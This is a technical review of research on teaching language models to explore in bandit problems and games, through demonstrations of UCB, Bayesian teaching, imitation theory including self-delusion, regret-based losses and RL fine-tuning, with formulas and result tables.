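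A model that always added the two numbers correctly and acted on the result would have matched UCB exactly, but even Pro fell far short of this. On the bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, Pro spread its choices almost as evenly as UCB after 100 steps (0.74 against 0.82 on the evenness scale used above). But it failed to concentrate on the best arm, even though the relevant numbers were in the prompt. After 1,000 steps, it had chosen that arm only 24% of the time, compared with 65% for UCB.

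### Demonstrations in the prompt and in training

The easiest way to use demonstrations is to put them in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. Nie and colleagues placed five UCB runs before the model's own history. Flash improved from 34.8% to 50.2% on bandits with summaries, but Pro fell from 60.0% to 56.4% on the same problems and from 64.3% to 25.0% on the contextual problems.

Nie and colleagues suggest that their hand-made examples disrupted the larger model's chain of thought. They did not test this explanation, and it fits poorly with their published prompts, which ask only for an option and in some cases forbid any explanation. On ordinary bandits, Pro may have had less to gain because it was already much better than Flash.

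The large fall on the contextual problems has another possible cause. According to the appendix, Pro's demonstrations for those problems were raw histories, while its own prompt contained UCB values. Flash scored 42.9% with the same mismatch, slightly less than with no demonstrations, and 60.7% with matching demonstrations.

Fine-tuning helped Flash far more. With raw histories, its win-rate on bandits rose from 27.7% to 65.6%, above every version of the larger Pro. Nie and colleagues also fitted a curve to each system's regret:

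regret after T steps ≈ c × (log T)^α / Δ + β × T + d

Here Δ is the gap between the two best arms, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. If β is zero, regret grows sublinearly, as it does for UCB. Fine-tuned Flash reached a β of zero, and Pro came close with summaries or UCB values, while the Gemma models had linear regret in nearly every version. Fewer systems reached zero on the harder problems. The runs were also limited in length, so the fitted curves could miss a small linear term that would dominate later.

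The contextual score of 89.3%, or 25 wins out of 28, looks close to the algorithm's 27. But the fine-tuned model reached it only with a program calculating UCB's values beside it. Different combinations of training and testing show how much this mattered:

| Flash on contextual problems | Tested with raw history | Tested with UCB values |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.0 | 46.4 |
| Fine-tuned on raw histories | 28.6 | 64.3 |
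| Fine-tuned with UCB values | 28.6 | 89.3 |

Training with UCB's calculated values did not help once those values were removed. The model had apparently become better at using them without learning to calculate them itself.

On ordinary bandits, fine-tuning with UCB values failed. The fine-tuned model reached 28.3%, below untrained Flash with the same information (32.2%), and a second version, trained on easier bandits, reached only 10.4%. Nie and colleagues argue that complete sequences of actions and rewards contain richer information for training. This could explain the contrast with the contextual problems, where the prompts gave UCB's values along with the raw history rather than a summary. Yet a model needs only the values to reproduce UCB's choices, so it remains unclear why training on them did so badly.

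### Easy and hard demonstrations

Nie and colleagues drew their demonstrations from either the easiest or the hardest bandit setting with rewards of 0 or 1. The easiest had five arms, a large gap and arbitrary video names, while the hardest had 20 arms, a small gap and descriptive clothing names.

| Flash on all 16 bandits | Easy demonstrations | Hard demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, as summaries | 50.2 | 43.0 |
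| Fine-tuned on raw histories | 54.5 | 65.6 |

Their explanation is that five examples are too few to convey what UCB does when there are many arms and the differences are small. An easy run makes the pattern more obvious. Fine-tuning uses many more examples, so the model can learn subtler patterns, and a model trained only on easy bandits may fit them too closely to do well elsewhere. Easy runs may also teach less, since UCB soon finds the best arm and then mostly keeps choosing it.

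The experiment does not isolate difficulty, however. The easy runs lasted 300 steps and the hard ones 1,000. With 50 runs in each set, the easy set had about 15,000 training examples and the hard set about 50,000. The hard data also had the same number of arms as half the test problems, while the easy data had the same number as the other half. More data, more arms or different names could each account for part of the advantage in fine-tuning.

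What the model learned from the easy data carried over to larger problems. On hard bandits with 20 arms, untrained Flash had a win-rate of 34.0% with summaries. Five easy demonstrations with five arms raised this to 43.0%. Flash fine-tuned on easy five-armed bandits reached 48.4% with only a raw history. It can't have memorised which arm to choose, because the test bandits had different arms and rewards.

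### Copying the action or the reasoning

UCB's demonstrations can include its calculation as well as its choice of arm. Schmied and colleagues compared training Gemma 2 with and without the reasoning behind each choice. In action cloning, the model learns to predict only the arm, while in thought cloning it learns to write out the reasoning before choosing the arm. UCB does not produce reasoning in words, so a program turned its arithmetic into text.

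One published example, from a run with five buttons, lists each button's press count, average and UCB value. Red has been pressed three times, with an average of 1.13 and a UCB value of 1.71, and green four times, with an average of 0.54 and a UCB value of 1.04. After a statement that red has the highest value, the text ends with "ACTION=red". In an earlier example from the same run, two buttons are still untried, so the action is to press one of them.

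For each combination of number of arms and noise level, Schmied and colleagues generated 32,000 UCB runs of 50 steps, or 1.6 million decisions. They trained on these runs with and without the reasoning, and both versions reached a regret close to UCB's on these short bandits. The result without reasoning, called action cloning, is more surprising because the model has to choose an arm directly from the raw history, without writing down any counts or averages.

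Schmied and colleagues expect thought cloning to be better on more complex problems, but their bandits were too simple to show a difference. Writing the reasoning is slower. They allowed up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) per decision with reasoning and 16 without. People can check the calculation in the written reasoning, but it can contain arithmetic errors, which a later section covers.

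The printed examples use a simplified version of UCB that calculates the bonus as √(1/N), without the log t, so it can permanently drop a good arm after a bad first reward. The difference may hardly matter over 50 steps, but over longer runs a model that copied this rule perfectly could also get stuck without the good arm.

Nie and colleagues' model stayed further from UCB than Schmied and colleagues' model did, but Nie and colleagues trained on far fewer runs from a single type of bandit and tested on all 16. Schmied and colleagues had hundreds of times as many runs and tested on bandits much like those in the training data. Chen and colleagues, who also fine-tuned on UCB's choices, report regret comparable to that of UCB and Thompson sampling. The gap Nie and colleagues found is therefore not a general limit of the method, at least on short and familiar problems.

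### Bayesian demonstrations

UCB gives one correct choice for almost every history. Thompson sampling is random, so the same history can lead to different arms in different runs. Fine-tuning on demonstrations can, in principle, teach a model this randomness. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) show that the loss is lowest when the model gives every action the same probability as the teacher. A perfectly trained model would then reproduce Thompson sampling if its replies were sampled from those probabilities. At temperature 0, it would always pick the most probable arm, and the exploration would disappear.

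Thompson sampling updates a belief from evidence, then draws a choice from that belief. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) taught language models something close to the first step in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, who then reveals which flight was the right one. To do well, the model has to infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. The task doesn't require exploration, because the model gets the same information whatever it recommends.

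The teacher, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by assigning equal probability to 624 possible sets of preferences. After each round, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given new evidence, and bases its next recommendation on the result. It is often wrong in the early rounds. For comparison, Qiu and colleagues also trained models on an "oracle" that had access to the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. Each training set had ten conversations per user.

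The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B in the last round. Random choice among three flights would be right 33% of the time. The Bayesian Assistant reached 81% on flights. None of the models was trained on hotels or web shopping.

| Gemma 2 9B | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Trained on the oracle | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 76% | 66% | 73% |

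Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same ranking on every task, with the Bayesian Assistant's educated guesses making better training data than the oracle's correct answers. Qiu and colleagues had expected this because the guesses show how to remain uncertain and adjust. Another possible explanation is that the model cannot learn to predict the oracle's first recommendation reliably, because it depends on preferences that are not in the prompt, whereas the Bayesian Assistant's choice depends only on the conversation so far.

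The transfer to web shopping matters because nobody has a practical Bayesian solution for that task. The products are real, and the possible preferences are too varied to list. Training directly on shopping data worked better than transfer, but such data may be expensive or unavailable.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, a follow-up focused on Gemma 2 9B, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined whether these models had acquired beliefs or only the right answers. The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant agreed with it in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the version trained on the oracle. Its mistakes were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last choice.

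Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained simple linear models, called probes, to read the assistant's beliefs from the network's internal activity. The probes worked from the middle layers onward, and were more accurate for the model with Bayesian training. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also altered the encoded beliefs, which changed the recommendations to some extent. Copying beliefs from the Bayesian-trained model into the oracle-trained one made it agree more with the assistant, but still less than the Bayesian-trained model did. Bayesian training had apparently improved both the beliefs and the way the model used them.

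### What the method needs

Fine-tuning on demonstrations requires a method that can already solve the training problems, such as UCB for bandits. In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) worked on problems where each action also changes the situation. In one, a system must choose at each step between charging and working, and working earns a higher reward when its energy is high. They calculated the best policy for each of 3,200 training tasks and fine-tuned a language model on runs of those policies.

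Over 15 steps, the trained model fell 15% short of the best possible reward, compared with 43% for the untrained model. But it did not have to explore, because each prompt contained two runs by the best policy for that same task. When the prompt contained random runs, the trained model's shortfall on five-step tasks rose from about 3% to about 20%, which was worse than the untrained model's 15.9% with good examples. The method thus needed the best policy both for training and to supply examples in the prompt for every new task. Zhang and colleagues say this dependence should be reduced.

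The history must also fit into the prompt. Schmied and colleagues limited their bandits to 50 steps because longer histories took too much memory during training. Summarizing the history solves this problem for ordinary bandits but not for contextual ones.

To test the effect of missing history, Ma and colleagues distilled UCB into small transformers trained from scratch and interrupted each bandit halfway through its 100 pulls with a series of meaningless steps that gave no reward. A transformer with a short context no longer had access to the first 50 pulls and had to start exploring again. One with a longer context did well when the interruption lasted 50 steps, as in training, but much worse at 100 or 200. A third version compressed older history into a fixed number of internal memory slots, and its regret matched UCB's at both longer interruptions.

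## What imitation can and cannot teach about exploration

UCB starts each bandit without knowing which arm is best, so a record of its play includes the moves it made to find out. A demonstrator who already knows the best arm has no reason to make those moves, and a model trained on that demonstrator's play can get stuck on its own first guess. Yet models trained only on correct answers have also learned to explore. The result depends on whether the person or program that chose the actions in the history already knew the answer.

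### Learning from correct answers

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), on correct answers. They generated many five-armed bandits. For each one, a program recorded up to 500 random pulls, choosing arms with frequencies that varied from bandit to bandit. The label was the arm with the highest true average reward, which the researchers knew because they had built the bandit. The transformer learned to predict this label from the history, even from just its first few steps.

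On new bandits, the DPT chose its own arms and matched the regret of UCB and Thompson sampling, although no label had ever told it to explore. This follows from the way the loss treats uncertainty. Suppose the same history H comes up in many training bandits, and arm A is the best in 70% of them and arm B in 30%. If the model gives B a probability of p, its average loss on that history is

−0.7 × log(1 − p) − 0.3 × log p.

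The loss is lowest at p = 0.3, where it equals 0.61. A model that gave B only 1% would have an average loss of 1.39, because it would pay a large penalty in the 30% of cases where B is the label. The same holds for any number of arms, so a perfect predictor satisfies

π(a | H) = P(arm a is the best | H).

Thompson sampling picks each arm with exactly this probability, so sampling from the model's output is Thompson sampling. It picks B 30% of the time. Always taking the most likely output never picks B, unless later rewards from A make B more likely than A. Lee and colleagues sampled when the model had to learn a new bandit by playing it, and took the most likely arm when it had to choose from a fixed history.

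The calculation also shows what the histories must be like. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is facing a particular bandit b is proportional to

P(b) × Π P(rᵢ | aᵢ, b) × Π P(aᵢ | earlier steps, b),

where aᵢ and rᵢ are the arm and reward at step i, and Π means multiplying over all steps. The terms measure how common the bandit is, how well it explains the rewards, and how likely the player was to choose those arms in it. If the player knew nothing about b beyond the history, the term for the player's choices is the same for every b and cancels out. Lee and colleagues call such histories compliant. They prove that any two compliant sources covering the same possible histories lead to the same perfectly trained model, so random play can serve as well as a good algorithm.

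The student can outperform the algorithm that generated its training histories. In one experiment, the arms' rewards depended on a few shared features. Thompson sampling generated the histories without using this structure, but the DPT learned to use it and performed nearly as well as an algorithm that was given the features in advance.

The proof assumes a perfect fit to the training data, and the regret guarantee weakens if the new tasks were rare in training. Learning probabilities from correct answers can also be inefficient, which may be one reason training on Qiu and colleagues' oracle worked less well than training on their Bayesian Assistant. Each oracle answer reflects only one of the possible sets of preferences, so a model may need many answers to estimate the probabilities the assistant has already calculated.

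Training on correct answers cannot teach a model to take actions whose only use is to gain information. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two doors, one hiding gold (a reward of 10) and the other a tiger (a reward of −100). Listening at the doors has a reward of −1 and, in the simplest version, reveals where the tiger is. An expert who already knows where it is never listens. A student who imitates the expert opens a door at random and gets −45 on average, while one who listens first gets 9 (ignoring any discount for delay). A perfectly trained DPT would not listen either, because listening is never the best action for someone who knows the answer. This problem doesn't arise in an ordinary bandit, because you learn about an arm by pulling it, and any arm might be the best.

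### Copying a learner, and drifting away from it

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) covers both DPT and the imitation of algorithms such as UCB in one theory. It proves that, with enough data, the trained model approximates the demonstrator's choice averaged over everything the model cannot observe. When the labels name the best arm, this average is Thompson sampling. UCB's choices depend only on the history, which the model does observe, so the model approximates UCB itself, including its exploratory pulls. The model also copies the demonstrator's faults, so training on more runs of an algorithm that explores badly will not produce a model that explores well.

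The bound on the difference in total reward between teacher and student grows with T² / √n, where T is the number of steps in a run and n is the number of training runs. This leaves out logarithmic factors, the size of the model class and any error that arises because the model cannot represent the teacher. If the runs were twice as long, the same guarantee would require 16 times as many runs.

The T² reflects the student's drift away from the histories its teacher produced. Suppose the student makes a wrong choice once in 1,000 steps on those histories. Over 100 steps, that averages only 0.1 errors per run. But an error can lead to a history that the teacher would never have produced, which the student was not trained on. If every later choice is then wrong, the average rises to about 5 errors per run. Errors in bandit problems compound less than in this worst case, because the student can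 still choose correctly on the step after a wrong pull.

The usual remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The student acts, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each history the student reached, and these examples are added to the training data. This can be slow when the teacher is a person, but UCB can label any bandit history almost instantly.

### The delusion of an uninformed imitator

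Drift shrinks as the student becomes more accurate. But even a perfect predictor has a different problem if the demonstrator knew something the student cannot see. It uses its own actions as evidence about the world, which Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*.

For example, a two-armed bandit might have one arm that pays out 75% of the time and another that pays out 25%, with each arm equally likely to be the good one. The expert knows which arm is good and pulls it 90% of the time. A model trained on many of these runs correctly learns that the expert's pulls reveal the good arm.

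Now the model plays alone. It has no information, so it picks an arm at random, say A, and gets no reward. In the training data, an expert's pull of A followed by no reward has a probability of 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 if A is good and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 if B is good. The model's prediction therefore corresponds to a 75% chance that A is good, and it pulls A again with a probability of 70%. But the model's own pull was random, so only the missing reward is evidence about which arm is good. Given that evidence, the chance that A is good is 25%, and an imitator using this figure would pull A again only 30% of the time.

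| Failed pulls of A in a row | Chance that A is good, with the model's pulls counted as an expert's | Chance that A is good, from the rewards alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |

Each failure should make the model less confident in A, but it makes the model more confident. In the formula above, the term for the player's choices does not cancel because the expert's histories are not compliant. The model should keep that term when it is predicting an expert, but not when it made the choices itself.

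The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, meaning actions set from outside rather than by their usual causes. In the notation of causal inference, the model should choose its next action from P(next action | do(own past actions), past rewards) instead of P(next action | own past actions, past rewards). This drops the term for the player's choices, so the model learns from the effects of its actions but not from having chosen them. If the expert always picks the best arm, the result is again Thompson sampling.

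Ortega and colleagues compared the two rules on a five-armed bandit, in three runs of 20 pulls each. When the model's pulls counted as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. When they counted as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three.

To train a network to follow the second rule, Ortega and colleagues propose "counterfactual teaching". The model takes its own action, which stays in the history, and the expert then reveals what it would have done. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. The procedure resembles DAgger, which was designed to correct drift, a problem that matters less as the student improves. Here, the expert's corrections are necessary regardless of the model's size or the amount of data. A fixed set of expert runs is not enough in general, because it does not show what would have happened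 after a different action.

Networks trained in practice show the same problem. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) trained recurrent networks on unlimited expert runs from the five-armed bandit. The networks closely matched the deluded rule and did much worse than the expert. DAgger solved the problem in three simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft whose controls might be swapped.

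The delusion is strongest when the expert is reliable and the rewards are noisy. If the expert in the two-armed example were right only 60% of the time, one failure would lower the model's estimate of the chance that A is good to 33%, and the model would usually switch. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a similar bandit with five arms, a slight change in the reliability of the expert or the feedback could determine whether the deluded rule matched the expert or repeated its first arm for all 2,000 steps. The rule that ignored its own actions succeeded whenever the feedback carried any information.

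### When repeating a first choice helps

A student can sometimes benefit from acting as if an expert had made its first choice. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it, but the student can see only a short distance. Averaged over the two possible goal positions, the teacher's advice is to go left half the time and right half the time, so the paper predicts that a student following it will wander. A better plan is to pick either direction and keep going until an end comes into view.

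*PAST* (2026) proves that imitation can teach a language model nothing when it learns from a better-informed copy of itself. The task is to write a string of ones and zeros that are all the same. The student flips a fair coin for each digit, so it nearly always fails on long strings. The teacher receives one random digit in advance and repeats it, so it always succeeds. But when the teacher advises the student on the student's own attempts, the digit it was given is equally likely to be a one or a zero at every point. Its advice therefore averages out to a coin flip, and the student learns nothing. Training on the teacher's own strings would work, since each digit in them matches the one before.

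Lee and colleagues use this effect deliberately in tasks where one attempt takes many steps. In the version of DPT they analyse, the model treats its actions in the current attempt as if an informed expert had chosen them, so it sticks to one guess until the attempt ends. It then adds the attempt to the ordinary history, where the actions no longer count as evidence.

Teachers given extra information have caused more visible problems in recent work on mathematical reasoning. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), students of such teachers wrote phrases such as "the given solution" even though they had received only the question. The teacher's advantage can be large. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a teacher with the reference solution rescued 77% of a small model's failed attempts, compared with 37% for the student. But the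 student doesn't see the solution, so it can learn only the average of the teacher's predictions over the solutions the teacher might have been given.

### Human decisions as demonstrations

People write with knowledge and intentions that don't fully appear in their text, so a language model's pretraining data contains many demonstrators who know things the model can't see. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". Text that names an author usually comes from someone who knows who the author is, so the model then continues as if its guess were a fact.

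They also describe a second problem, which arises when a model learns to predict successful actions from mostly poor players. In their card game, a player makes three choices between diamonds and hearts. Three diamonds always win, starting with hearts wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among random players, a first diamond leads to a win only a quarter of the time. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with diamonds only a third of the time, although it would play the remaining cards perfectly. Retraining the model on its own play solves this, because a first diamond now always leads to a win. After three more rounds of retraining, it would start with diamonds 80% of the time.

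Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, give conditions under which pretraining on human decisions would produce low regret. They mostly study a setting where the model sees the loss of every option after each round, and where an opponent may choose the losses. Regret is then the extra loss compared with the best single option in hindsight. The theorem makes these assumptions about the training text:

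- Each decision has a hidden set of true losses, such as a person's real taste in films.
- The text before the decision gives noisy observations of these losses, such as how often the person clicked on each film.
- The text then names the option that is truly best, for example from a survey answer.
- The true losses and the noise follow normal distributions, and the model is flexible enough to fit the text perfectly.

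The model then behaves as if it added random noise to each option's total loss so far and picked the option with the lowest result. This is the follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithm, whose regret grows sublinearly even when the losses change arbitrarily. Much as in the argument for DPT, a model that predicts the best option from noisy evidence reproduces the uncertainty about which option is best.

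Park and colleagues assume that the text before the decision records losses but no choices by an informed person, which excludes the conditions that cause self-delusion. Real text often contains both losses and such choices. Park and colleagues accept that their assumptions may not hold for models such as GPT-4. A fitted version of their noisy-choice model predicted GPT-4's behaviour well where GPT-4's regret was low and poorly where it was high. This result fits the theory but does not show that pretraining worked in the assumed way.

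GPT-4 had sublinear regret in most of these tests. This is compatible with its failures on Krishnamurthy and colleagues' button task, because a model that sees every option's loss doesn't need to explore. Randomness in its choices mainly keeps an opponent from predicting them. GPT-4 failed when the losses of two options alternated with some noise, and when the program always gave the higher loss to the option GPT-4 favoured.

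For such cases, Park and colleagues propose training on regret itself. Their regret-loss is

L(θ) = the highest regret of the model with weights θ over all possible loss sequences.

The trainer samples some sequences, since nobody can check them all, and gives the most weight to those with the highest regret. The method needs no labels for the best action, but the trainer must know the losses of all options, including those the model did not choose. For a very simple one-layer transformer, minimising a version of this training loss provably produces follow-the-regularised-leader, another standard low-regret algorithm. Small transformers trained this way had low regret on both sequences on which GPT-4 failed, though GPT-4 still did better in repeated games.

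That proof let the model output any point within a ball, but choosing among options requires probabilities that add up to 1. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) covers this case and adds a stricter loss based on swap regret. Swap regret measures how much a player could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, such as playing B each time they had played A.

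## Reinforcement learning from the rewards of bandits and games

RL fine-tuning needs only a score for the choices the model makes, not a teacher's choices or the rewards of options the model passed over. Schmied and colleagues lowered Gemma 2's regret this way, although its exploration stayed well short of UCB's. Chen and colleagues' models came closer to UCB, most reliably when they were rewarded for making the same choices as UCB, but that reward requires a teacher.

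### One training step

In Schmied and colleagues' bandit tasks, the model reads the raw history and writes its reasoning and an action in at most 256 tokens. The program plays the action and records the reward. During training, it subtracts 5 from the reward if the reply contains no valid action. The model soon learns to state its action in the right form.

The model plays 16 bandits from a pool of 512, for 50 steps each, which gives 800 decisions. For each decision, the program adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the run and subtracts a baseline, an estimate of what the model would normally earn, to get the advantage. The update makes every token in the reply, including the reasoning, more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The model then plays new bandits with its updated weights. At 128 decisions per update, the 30,000 updates use about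 3.8 million decisions.

A few lucky runs could change the model too much, so Schmied and colleagues maximise the clipped objective of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL method from 2017, with an added penalty:

average of min(ρ × Adv, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Adv) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Adv is the advantage, and the ratio ρ is the reply's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. With ε = 0.2, the clip function keeps this ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. For a reply with an advantage of 2, making the reply 10% more likely raises the first term from 2 to 2.2, and making it 20% more likely raises the term to 2.4. Larger increases in probability leave the term at 2.4, so they bring no further gain. Similarly, when a reply has a negative advantage, lowering its probability by more than 20% brings no further gain.

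The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities π have moved from those of the original model, π₀. With β = 0.05, this penalty discourages the model from producing odd or unreadable text. It also makes the original model's habits, including greedy ones, slightly harder to unlearn. Chen and colleagues left the penalty out because they found it unnecessary when the reward comes from the game rather than from a learned model of people's preferences.

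### Assigning credit over 50 noisy choices

Exploration is hard to learn from rewards because its benefit comes late and only some of the time. Suppose the model tries a new arm at step 10. On average this lowers reward by 0.3 straight away, but there is a one-in-five chance that the new arm gives 0.2 more reward than the old one on each of the 40 remaining steps, a total of 8. The pull is worthwhile because its average gain is 1/5 × 8 − 0.3 = 1.3, but four times out of five it only loses reward. If each reward has a standard deviation of 1, noise alone gives the total from step 10 onwards a standard deviation of about 6.4. It would take more than 100 comparable pulls to distinguish the average gain clearly from this noise.

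An exploratory pull that finds a better arm also receives no credit if the model then ignores that arm. Each decision consists of up to 256 tokens that share one advantage, so only averaging over many replies can separate useful lines of reasoning from irrelevant ones in the same reply.

On math problems, researchers often reduce this noise by having the model answer the same question several times and comparing the answers. Doing the same in a bandit would mean returning to the same step and replaying the rest of the run from there. Schmied and colleagues considered that impractical for tasks with many steps.

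Chen and colleagues instead trained a critic, a model that predicts future reward from any point in the text. An action then gets credit for the difference between what happened and what the critic expected. For the last token of a reply, the difference is

δ = rₜ + 0.95 × V(next prompt) − V(text so far),

where rₜ is the reward and V is the critic's prediction. For earlier tokens, δ is just the change in the prediction when the model adds a token. A token's advantage is the sum of its own δ and all later ones in the run, with later steps of the bandit counting for less.

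The discount of 0.95 applies between steps of the bandit, not between tokens, so a reward 20 steps away counts for 36% of an immediate one. If it applied to each token, a 300-token reply would shrink all later rewards to almost nothing. Discounting reduces noise but also undervalues exploration whose benefits come late.

### Gemma 2 after 30,000 updates

Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 on bandits with 5, 10 and 20 arms, and regret fell for both. The 2B model improved at all three levels of noise. On film recommendations, it barely matched random choice before training, but afterwards it performed about as well as contextual UCB over 50 steps. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights, did not improve the larger models' decisions enough to be useful.

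The 2B model also explored more after 30,000 updates, with action coverage rising by about 12 percentage points with ten arms and 13 with twenty. It had tried only 40% of the ten arms before training, so it still left about half of them untried. A bonus of +1 for each new arm raised coverage further, to 70%. The tests used temperature 0, so the extra exploration came from the learned policy and not from random sampling.

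Coverage was below its starting level after 10,000 updates and recovered only later. This would be expected if training first strengthens the habit of choosing the best arm seen so far, which brings immediate reward, and needs far more data to detect the delayed benefit of trying others. Schmied and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Frequency bias decreased but did not disappear. When a history repeated its last action up to ten times, the 2B model's share of choices going to the most frequent action fell from 70% to 35%. With many more repetitions, the model still mostly chose the most frequent action. The share of "other" actions rose from 8% to 35%, but this category includes every action except the most frequent one and the one with the best record, so the increase does not show that the model chose well.

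Schmied and colleagues also conclude that RL narrows the knowing-doing gap. Their 2025 version gives little direct evidence for this, since it measures the gap only in the untrained 27B model and reports RL results for the two smaller ones.

### Tic-tac-toe

Schmied and colleagues used tic-tac-toe to test a game in which each move changes the situation, unlike pulling an arm in a bandit. The prompt showed the board as a grid of numbers, and the model earned 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They trained the 2B model for 12,000 updates against three opponents: a random player, a tree-search program that looks ahead through possible games, and a weakened version of the tree-search program that made half its moves at random.

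Against the random player, the average return rose from 0.15 to 0.75. The paper describes 0.15 as winning 15% of games, but because a loss earns −1, the average return is the share of wins minus the share of losses. When two random players play each other, the one who moves first averages about 0.30. The untrained model moves first in the paper's example, so it may have been playing worse than a random player would.

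Against the full tree search, the return rose from −0.95 to 0. No policy can do better against a perfect opponent, because tic-tac-toe ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly.

These results depended on the prompt listing the legal moves. Without the list, the return against the random player reached only 0.45, because the model also had to work out which squares were free. Reading a board is a different skill from deciding what to try, though Schmied and colleagues see the lower return as another sign of poor exploration. The game requires little in-context exploration, since the rules are fixed and the whole board is visible. The improvement mainly shows that training-time exploration, trying different moves over thousands of games, can teach a small model a better strategy.

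### Reasoning and the token budget

Reasoning matters during training as well as during play. When Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B model without a chain of thought, it barely reached the level of the untrained model with one. Yet the same model had matched UCB without any reasoning when it learned from UCB's choices. The model can therefore represent a policy that maps histories directly to good actions, but RL without reasoning did not find it. Reasoning probably helps RL find a good policy because different chains of thought lead to different actions, which the update can then compare.

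Performance also depended on how long the model could reason. When limited to 16 or 64 tokens per decision, the model learned to write very short rationales, which avoided the penalty for missing actions but did not help it choose. With 512 tokens instead of the usual 256, the 2B model performed as well as the 9B model did after RL, and its replies grew longer during training.

With 500 tokens of extra reasoning per decision, one run of 50 steps requires up to 25,000 tokens, and Schmied and colleagues found that generating them could take up most of the training time.

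### Three reward signals

Chen and colleagues tested whether a different reward could make the credit problem easier. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B) and gave them a summarised history. In each of 500 training rounds, the model played 64 new five-armed bandits for 50 steps each. The prompts showed the ordinary bandit rewards, and only the reward used to update the weights differed.

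| Reward signal | Reward for choosing arm a at step t | What the trainer must have |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | rₜ, the reward the arm gave | Only the game |
| Regret-based | (μ(a) − lowest μ) / (highest μ − lowest μ) | The true average of every arm |
| UCB-matching | 1 if UCB would choose a from the same history, otherwise 0 | An algorithm that already plays well |

The five-arm example from the first section shows how they differ. After those 20 pulls, UCB with C = 0.5 picks arm 4. Suppose the true averages of arms 0 to 4 are −0.5, 0.2, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.9, so arm 2 is the best. The raw rewards below are one possible set of draws.

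| Choice | Raw | Regret-based | UCB-matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Arm 4 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 1 |

The raw signal happens to favour the wrong arm here. It needs no outside information, so it could also work in a real application where nobody knows the true averages. However, it passes all the noise on to the update.

The regret-based signal removes the noise from the score of each choice. It does not directly reward exploration, since pulling arm 0 to learn about it scores 0, and any benefit still has to come from better choices later. Chen and colleagues state that this signal leaves the best policy unchanged in theory. That would be true if they only subtracted a fixed amount for each bandit, but the formula also divides by the difference between the best and worst arms. Choosing the worst arm therefore lowers the score by the same amount whether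 the two differ by 0.1 or by 2. This encourages a model to explore for small differences more than raw rewards would.

The UCB-matching signal gives each choice its full reward immediately. When UCB would try a neglected arm, the model gets a reward of 1 for trying it, regardless of the arm's outcome. Chen and colleagues could therefore ignore all later steps when calculating the advantage. Computing the signal doesn't require the arms' true averages, since UCB uses the same counts and observed averages that the model sees. Unlike in demonstration fine-tuning, the model writes its own reasoning and makes its own choices, so training also corrects it in situations that UCB would not have reached.

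### Why the smaller model needed a teacher

The next table shows how often each model chose the best arm in 50-step runs on new bandits similar to those it was trained on. UCB chose it 68% of the time. The last row is for models that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on UCB's written calculations.

| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 45% |
| RL, raw reward | 32% | 61% |
| RL, regret-based reward | 39% | 64% |
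| RL, UCB-matching reward | 60% | 71% |
| Demonstrations | 70% | 69% |

The 7B model learned from all three signals. The 3B model made large gains only with the signal that used UCB. It made some gains with the other two, and these were clearer in runs of 300 steps. There, its share rose from 33% to 49% with the raw reward and to 57% with the regret-based one, but it remained far behind the 7B model.

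Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of assigning credit over many steps. The comparison of signals supports this, since removing the noise from each choice helped the 3B model a little, while removing the need to look ahead helped it a lot. But the 3B model also did worse with the UCB-matching reward than with demonstrations, although neither requires looking ahead, so Chen and colleagues infer that small models have trouble with RL itself.

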